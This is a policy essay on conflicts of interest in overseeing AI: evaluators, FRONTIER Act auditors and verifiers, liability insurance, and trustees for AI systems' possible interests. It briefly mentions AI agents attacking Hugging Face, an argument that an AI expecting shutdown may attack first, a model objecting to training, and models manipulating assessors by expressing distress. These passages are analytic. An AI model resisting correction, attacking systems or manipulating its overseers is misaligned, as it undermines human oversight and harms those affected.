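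In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be embedded in AI companies with the same access as employees. It says that testing only the finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators in this way in September 2026 and compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's role at any time.

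OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Apollo's part is a four-month pilot with six evaluators, according to a notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). Embedding lets evaluators see more but also gives them more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Because the pilot is so short, OpenAI will soon have to decide whether to continue it, perhaps while the evaluators are still writing their reports.

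A legal right of access would reduce this pressure. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the Hugging Face attack only with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony.

### Compliance auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give some outside evaluators a right of access. It would create one role for auditors, who would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and another for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would judge whether the framework is good enough. An IVO is a private body, licensed or approved by a government, that checks an AI developer or product against safety goals.

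| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hire one, by size over the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Limits on pay | Payment cannot depend on the results | The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest |
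| Re-checking | No required second audit | The Commerce Department can order another assessment at any time |

Under the proposed rules, a developer could not hire a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the findings. These rules would ban an auditor from taking shares in the developer or a bonus for a clean report. The developer could still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor on a fixed fee could lose income by reporting a violation.

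The bill's definitions section does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free tokens or the hope of a later contract would count. The bill is also less strict about individuals. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but the bill does not expressly bar them from owning shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues would at least ban lead auditors from holding such shares directly.

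Re-checking is the weakest part of the compliance audit, because nobody has to repeat any of the tests. The developer must publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials, but an auditor who skipped some of the work, as many in Gujarat did, might still go undetected.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

IVOs would have more independence than compliance auditors in some respects. The largest developers would have to show their IVO unredacted records and give it access to staff and systems, including models used only inside the company. Embedded evaluators today have no right to such access. A developer that refused could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access.

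The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would stop a developer from suppressing an unfavourable report, as a bond issuer could when it saw a credit rating before deciding whether to publish it. If new information invalidated an earlier approval, the IVO would have to submit another report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

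The developer would still choose the IVO, and the bill does not stop the developer from dismissing it after a harsh report. The bill also does not require the assessment's lead partner to rotate, although rotation is one of the better-supported safeguards for financial auditors. The Commerce Department could add rules on both when it writes its regulations.

Few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so each client would be valuable. If six developers paid equal fees and were split evenly among three IVOs, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income. The bill requires IVOs to show their independence from the AI industry, but that industry would pay most of their fees. The ban on pay that depends on results applies only to compliance auditors. The bill leaves the details of conflict rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to issue them.

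King expects reputation to keep IVOs honest, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer in a hurry might still want one that is lenient. His other argument, that IVOs would fear losing their licences, is better because the government would revoke them, not the client.

The government could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings or check whether the developer had fixed a problem. This is the closest the bill comes to a back-check, but it does not require officials to order these assessments, pick cases at random or use a different IVO. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that someone would re-measure a fifth of their readings. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, but it would study the market as a whole, not repeat individual assessments.

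### When an IVO gets it wrong

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that models the IVO had verified failed to control catastrophic risk acceptably, even if no accident had happened. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer had failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to record bad news, which client-paid checkers usually lack. It may also lead to long lists of minor faults, since an IVO could later lose its licence over any fault it leaves out.

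Suppose, with invented figures, that approving a doubtful safety framework makes a developer 20 percentage points more likely to renew a contract that earns the IVO $20 million in profit. Leniency is then worth $4 million on average to the IVO. If its licence is worth $100 million in future profits, the threat of revocation outweighs this gain only if leniency raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 4 percentage points. Even occasional re-checks could raise it that much, as long as officials acted on what they found.

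Regulators might hesitate to revoke the licence of an independent verification organization (IVO). The bill defines acceptable control of catastrophic risk as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, and honest experts can disagree about both the benefits and the risk. If only two or three IVOs existed, revoking one licence could also leave developers with nobody to assess them. Judges have faced the same problem when they could not easily replace a guardian.

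The bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model involved only if wilful misconduct, not mere carelessness, had caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, they would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the bill and the government's rules would have a complete defence. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI cyberattack that hurt nobody could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

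Without immunity, one lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt a small IVO, and careful organisations might refuse work that carried such a risk, as Bova and colleagues warned about heavy fines for auditors. But fear of lawsuits may also help keep checkers honest, as DeFond and colleagues suggested about financial auditors. Immunity would remove most of that fear, so keeping IVOs honest would depend more on their licences and reputations.

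Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The threat of shareholder lawsuits could push AI developers to hire auditors sooner. In January, a Fortune (2026) article on Miles Brundage's new auditing institute reported that shareholders could sue a listed AI company without safety auditors if an accident hurt its share price. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Shareholders would sue over their own losses, though, so this pressure is weaker for harm that falls mainly on people who don't own shares.

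### State laws and company proposals

States have mostly offered legal benefits to developers that volunteer for checks. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a milder law the same year. It creates a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Certification by one of them will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. These accounts come from *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

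The size of the legal benefit affects the IVO's incentives. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over several years. A certificate that gave full protection would be worth $100 million to it, and one that helped it avoid a quarter of the damages would be worth $25 million. A more valuable certificate gives the developer more reason to look for a lenient IVO, just as a more valuable credit rating gave bond issuers more reason to shop for one. California's bill would therefore have needed stronger limits on choosing and paying the IVO than Connecticut's pilot does.

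Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about those limits. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the plans they published in mid-2026. Anthropic called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. It also wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside evaluators found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's plan would let each developer hire its own auditor and give the government only an advisory role. Fathom considers OpenAI's separation of developer and checker the weakest, but Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and drafted model legislation for them. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pick their checkers, but only from a list of licensed ones.

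Anthropic's plan covers both how evaluators are paid and who chooses them, which is an advantage because the Gujarat trial tested a central pool only in combination with other changes. Who manages the pool also matters. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into an "AI Assessment Fund", which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start with money from its founding members. If the Forum also decided which evaluators got the money, developers would still be choosing their own evaluators, but collectively. The charge that funds the US audit regulator is a better model, because it is compulsory and the audit firms do not control how the regulator spends it.

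Supporters of IVOs disagree about competition. King thinks a free market of verifiers would attract the best people, and Freedman and Hadfield argue in Fortune that the FRONTIER Act would turn verification into a field of its own. Fathom wants many IVOs but admits that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. The evidence on credit ratings and car inspections supports that caution. If developers buy certificates to win customers, the customers may learn which ones to trust, but developers required by law to buy one may want whichever is easiest to get.

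### The case for compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI thinks independent verification organizations (IVOs) have a basic flaw, because the developers they certify would typically choose and pay them. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer is also a private company paid by the developer, but it loses its own money if it underestimates the risk.

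Suppose a developer must insure against an accident that would cost $5 billion. The accident has a 0.1% chance each year with good safeguards, for an expected cost to the insurer of $5 million, and a 1% chance with poor ones, for an expected cost of $50 million. The insurer can therefore offer a discount of up to $45 million a year for good safeguards. If the developer has poor safeguards but tricks the insurer into giving that discount, the insurer loses an average of $45 million a year, so it has a reason to send inspectors. Neither an IVO nor a credit rating agency normally bears such a loss.

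This system would also leave technical choices to people who know the models well. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets AI companies find the cheapest effective safeguards. An insurer with many clients might also pay for work that no client would fund alone. In a blog post, LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, which benefits a company that insures the whole street but not the owner of the house. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise fund research into faults that their models share.

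Insurance only works this way if developers are liable for the harm. Under current US law, according to Noema, they generally have to pay only if they neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the damage. Few precautions against new kinds of AI failure are well established, so an insurer might owe nothing after a serious accident and would have little reason to inspect. Trout (2024) would make developers liable even when they had done nothing wrong. He proposes a compulsory government insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used, and some of the money supports safety research. If the fee depended only on computing power, developers with better safeguards would not pay less.

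### Can insurers price and pay for AI disasters?

Insurers doubt that they can price AI risk. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and that another insurer described the technology as too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models a customer uses or whether the customer has safeguards in place. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk and did not verify customers' safeguards well enough to reduce it.

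These examples mainly concern companies that use AI. A frontier developer could more easily show one insurer its records and test results, but there are no past catastrophes to calculate a premium from. An insurer might guess that the annual risk was 0.1% or 1%, a tenfold difference in price in the example above. Developers would prefer the insurer with the lower guess.

The largest disasters would also cost more than any insurer could pay. If a developer had $5 billion of cover and its model caused $1 trillion of damage, the insurer would bear 0.5% of the loss. A safeguard that reduced the damage to $5 billion would save the public $995 billion but save the insurer nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore gives insurers much more reason to prevent moderate accidents than to reduce the damage from the worst ones.

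Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would place money in a special company and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, they would lose that money. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover, and the bonds' price would reflect what investors thought of the developer's safety. However, an actual disaster might not fit the bond's definition, and investors would rely on the same scarce information as insurers.

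Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, in which frontier AI companies would share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. They might then set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and monitor their rivals to protect their own money. Developers know better than almost anyone what to look for. But if they all wanted to release risky models quickly, each might overlook the others' faults in return for the same favour, and an extreme disaster could bankrupt both the joint insurer and its members.

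Ordinary insurers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn premiums only by accepting customers. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year to cover a 1% annual chance of a $5 billion loss. Its expected claims are $50 million a year, so it loses $30 million a year on average. Yet it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. An executive whose bonus depends on each year's profit could collect bonuses from this policy for years and retire before any accident. If developers can choose their insurer, competition could make low premiums and light inspections more common, and regulators would have to make sure that insurers charged enough and held enough capital.

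People who study AI insurance may have a stake in it, since experts on pricing AI risk may work for businesses that hope to sell the cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists a contact address for its author at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and discloses that the company did not fund the research. This connection does not make the paper's arguments wrong.

IVO reports could give insurers some of the information they lack, and an insurer with billions of dollars at stake could choose the IVO instead of the developer choosing it. The insurer would have a reason to choose carefully, because it loses money when the IVO misses a fault, at least up to the limit of the cover. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for this. It lets developers and IVOs redact the public version of each report to protect trade secrets and security, so an insurer would need the developer's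 permission to read the rest. The insurer could make that permission a condition of cover.

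## Proposals to give AI systems a trustee or a human owner

Some lawyers and AI researchers have proposed an overseer who would hold money for an AI system, own a company it runs or enforce its contracts. Auditors and insurers would protect people from AI systems, but this overseer would be more like a guardian or a performer's manager, because the system might have interests of its own and she would probably earn her income from its work.

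### Is there anyone to protect?

Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will matter morally by about 2035. A system might become conscious, or it might plan, reason and choose its actions in ways that give it moral standing even without consciousness.

Others think AI systems have no interests for a trustee to protect. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sees no evidence that current systems are conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Long and colleagues quote, believes conscious AI is far off and might be impossible, but he thinks ruling it out would be unwise.

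Mistakes in either direction could be serious. If AI systems have interests, ignoring those interests could harm every copy of a model. If they have none, money spent on protecting them would mainly benefit whoever was paid to look after them, when it could have helped people or animals.

### Companies that assess their own models

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that an AI system is currently its developer's property, so the company's leaders make essentially all the decisions about it. Anthropic, for example, sells its models' work and also assesses their welfare.

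Anthropic acknowledges this conflict of interest in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and admits that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. It also notes that people's judgement of whether a being matters can depend on how burdensome it would be to treat that being well. It writes that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with "less commercial pressure", and it apologises for any unnecessary harm it has caused Claude if Claude matters morally.

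Anthropic lets some Claude models end conversations with abusive users. It has also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of those it has released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. These measures probably cost far less than turning down paid work would. Anthropic says it would want to know if Claude did not want to work for it, but it would weigh any change against its commercial strategy.

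In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model had a mildly positive view of its circumstances. The evidence included automated interviews, choices between tasks, and signs of distress during training and use. The model's ratings were highly consistent across interviews, but training a model to sound content would also make its answers consistent. The most frequent concern in its answers was that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Its most consistent answer was that it would not consent to training that shapes such answers, though training could have produced that objection too.

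A company that cared only about appearances would probably have left this out. Anthropic also recorded welfare concerns about its own safeguards in a June assessment, and later specified that the concerns applied to an earlier version. Its April assessment included findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, which Anthropic later corrected to match the latest version of the group's report. But the developer still chooses the outsiders and writes the document where most readers will see their findings.

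By November, the next model's welfare assessment contained "few surprises", according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Similar results across models could mean that the models' welfare is stable, or that the company's methods keep missing the same things.

### To whom would a welfare officer answer?

The 2024 report by Long and colleagues also proposed that AI companies appoint an AI welfare officer. One of its main authors, Kyle Fish, joined Anthropic that autumn and later commented on the constitution's section about Claude's wellbeing.

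An officer who answered to the chief executive would be in much the same position as a company's safety staff. Suppose she owns $2 million in shares and recommends withdrawing a model from a service that accounts for 5% of the company's value. She would lose $100,000 if the company agreed, and the chief executive would probably lose far more.

She could answer to the board instead, as financial auditors do. At Anthropic, she might report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but its trustees could not order the company to change how it treats a model. A fixed term and a right to publish her objections would make her harder to silence. But the company would still choose her, and Long and colleagues themselves think AI welfare should not remain solely a matter for private companies.

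### People who hold an AI system's payments

A developer may want useful work from an AI system whose goals it does not trust. It could promise to pay the system after a few years of safe behavior, but the system cannot sue if the developer breaks that promise. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests a way to make the promise credible.

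Under one proposal, a company would sign separate contracts with several people whom the AI system trusts. Each person would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the company, and would promise the systems to spend any payment as the systems asked. The company would pay these people if it could verify that the systems had cooperated and would spend the money acceptably. Each person could sue the company for the payment, but nobody could sue that person for keeping the money.

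She could therefore gain the entire payment, and she could also profit from delaying it. One commenter wanted the people holding the money to make no payments until they judged that society could reliably detect dangerous AI systems. That might be sensible for public safety, but someone who held $10 million, earned 5% a year on it and kept the income would make $500,000 for every year she waited.

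The trustee also has a reason to encourage the system to accept poor terms, because she receives nothing unless it cooperates. Some candidates would have another conflict of interest. The proposal's list of people an AI system might trust includes Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution. She works for Anthropic, which the proposal gives as an example of a company that might make such promises. The proposal recommends dividing the money among many people, which would limit the damage one dishonest person could do, but all of them would still gain from the system's cooperation.

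A legally binding trust would be safer if someone could enforce it. The attorney general could do so, as with charitable trusts. The proposal relies on personal promises instead, partly because an AI system might not expect human courts to take its side. The system might also be unable to tell whether the contracts exist, since the company controls what the system sees and could fake the contracts. The proposal describes this as a big problem without a clever solution.

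### Companies run by AI and owned by humans

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, starts from a different problem. When many short-lived AI agents cause harm, a court may be unable to tell which agent did it or who was responsible. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public record would identify its owners.

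The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the right digital signature. The manager could give other agents narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100, and investigators could trace each action back to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems, whether or not they have feelings, to guard the A-corp's money because they need it to pursue their goals. Courts could then influence the systems by confiscating the money.

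An owner would presumably profit when her A-corp earned more, while limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as the default, would cap her losses. Suppose she has $100,000 invested, and a shortcut would earn her another $50,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $5 million in damage. If she can lose only her investment, her expected loss is $10,000, which leaves her with an expected gain of $40,000, while her victims face an expected uncompensated loss of $490,000. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue an owner's personal assets if she had put too little money into the company or had been negligent, and they would accept wider liability if that proved necessary in practice.

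The A-corp offers little protection to the AI systems that run it. They formally control its money, but owning the A-corp does not by itself oblige the human owner to consider their welfare. If the developer owned the A-corp, it could retrain the AI systems to spend the money as it preferred.

### Contracts that outsiders enforce

Salib and Goldstein would give highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their main aim is to protect humans. They argue that a system that expects its owner to shut it down or change its goals has a reason to attack first, but that regular trade would give both sides more to lose from a conflict. An AI system might, for example, provide a cancer cure in return for computing power to use for its own purposes.

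Several US states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, so a human or an organisation might have to act for them. Under one such proposal, an independent body would hold a model's weights and enforce the model's contracts. Licensed companies would run the model. The developer could recover its costs and make a limited profit, but could no longer alter the model freely.

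This would separate the enforcer from the developer, but not necessarily from the systems' earnings. If the body took 5% of $200 million a year in contracts, its budget would be $10 million, and it would lose $2 million of that if the AI systems turned down a fifth of their work. Its directors would have a conflict of interest like the mayor of Monroeville's. A fixed charge on developers would be safer, because the body's budget would not depend on how much the systems worked.

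### A trustee who takes 10%

Suppose a regulator appoints a trustee for an AI agent that earns $1 million a year by keeping companies' accounts. The table compares what she would make in one year from a 10% share of the agent's earnings and from a fixed fee of $100,000.

| What happens | 10% of earnings | Fixed yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works as planned | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The trustee halves its workload | $50,000 | $100,000 |
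| The developer doubles the number of copies at work | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The work ends for good after six months | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A developer can expand an AI agent's work almost at once if there are enough customers and computers, whereas Britney Spears could give only so many concerts under her conservatorship. If each copy of the agent has interests, doubling the number of copies could double the harm as well as the trustee's income.

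A fixed fee removes an overseer's reward for extra work, but she would still lose her income if the arrangement ended. Paying her for a full term, even if the AI agent stopped working, would solve that problem until the term ended.

The developer would probably set the workload, since it runs the computers. The trustee could object, but under the 10% fee each successful objection would reduce her pay. Letting her set the workload would be worse, because one person would control both the work and the money. It would be better to have a third party decide, for a fixed fee.

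The AI agent could not dismiss its trustee or ask a court to end the arrangement. A regulator could therefore have the trustee's appointment expire each year unless an independent reviewer found a reason to renew it.

An AI system's complaints would reach the developer first, because the developer keeps the logs. An outside body could hear them only if it could read those logs directly, including a random sample that neither the developer nor the trustee had selected. The outside body would also need the power to reduce the system's workload.

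### What survives retraining

Some safeguards used for humans do not depend on what the protected party says. For example, film studios have to pay 15% of a child actor's earnings into a blocked account. If customers had to do the same for an AI agent that earns $1 million a year, the account would receive $150,000 a year regardless of how the developer trained the agent.

Retraining could still affect what the agent asks to spend the money on. An agent trained to value its developer's success might ask to buy computing time from the developer, which would then get the $150,000 back. A ban on spending the fund with the developer or the trustee would prevent this. New York has a similar rule against guardians selling health care to their own wards.

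Separating control of the work from control of the money would also remain effective, because it changes what the humans gain and does not rely on the agent's approval. The agent's consent and complaints are much less reliable, because the developer can change both through training. Suppose the agent objects to 200 out of 1,000 tasks before retraining and to 10 afterwards. The work may suit it better now, or it may only have learned not to object, and nobody could tell which from its answers alone.

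A developer can make an AI system complain less without trying to hide anything. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 80% is worth much more than one with a 40% overlap, so companies have an ordinary commercial reason to retrain their systems. Anthropic wants Claude to be calm and secure but doesn't want it to mask negative states. Training for calmness could still make complaints rarer even if nothing about the work improved.

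Two of Anthropic's findings are ambiguous for this reason. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than most earlier models to choose measures for its own welfare over being helpful. It may have had fewer unmet needs, or training may have made it more eager to help. It also endorsed its constitution slightly more than Mythos 5 did, but Anthropic trains its models on documents like the constitution, so this may partly measure how well the training worked.

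The developer could store the version of the agent from before the retraining and let an outsider ask both versions about the same tasks, a check that no court could use with a human ward. If only the old version objected, the outsider would know that training had changed the answer, but not which answer reflected the agent's interests, or whether it had any.

A trustee could go further and demand a veto over retraining, but that could endanger the public, because a developer may have to quickly retrain an agent that is cheating customers or attacking other computers. A rule could instead require the developer to keep the old version and disclose any training on how the agent describes its treatment. This would give the trustee some evidence without delaying an urgent correction.

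### The gains from exaggeration

A trustee might also exaggerate an AI system's interests, and nobody could easily prove her wrong. Suppose regulators make developers pay into welfare funds and set each trustee's annual fee at 1% of the fund she manages. If her report persuades the regulators to increase her fund from $10 million to $50 million, her fee rises from $100,000 to $500,000.

Other people could gain too. Researchers who specialise in AI welfare would probably find it harder to raise money if everyone agreed that AI systems had no welfare. A developer might attract loyal users by suggesting that its chatbot has feelings, or cite the chatbot's interests when a regulator wanted to shut it down.

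Distress would be particularly easy to exaggerate, because a developer can train a model to express it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five AI models treated other models in seven settings. One of the five, Claude Opus 4.8, showed more consideration for models that expressed more distress. If human assessors react in the same way, a model trained to express distress could receive more money than one with an equal or better claim. A commenter on the payments proposal similarly worried that people would end up rewarding the models best at manipulating them.

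Using an AI model as the assessor would not avoid the problem. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to distress and also showed more consideration for models from their own families. A developer that used one of its models to assess another might therefore get a biased answer even if no one involved stood to profit.

The trustee who takes 10% of the agent's earnings has a reason to exaggerate the evidence that the agent has interests, because she keeps her position only while people believe it may have them. She also has a reason to understate any harm the work does to the agent, because she earns most when people believe there is none. Someone else should therefore judge both questions, for a fee that does not depend on the answers and with no prospect of becoming the agent's trustee.
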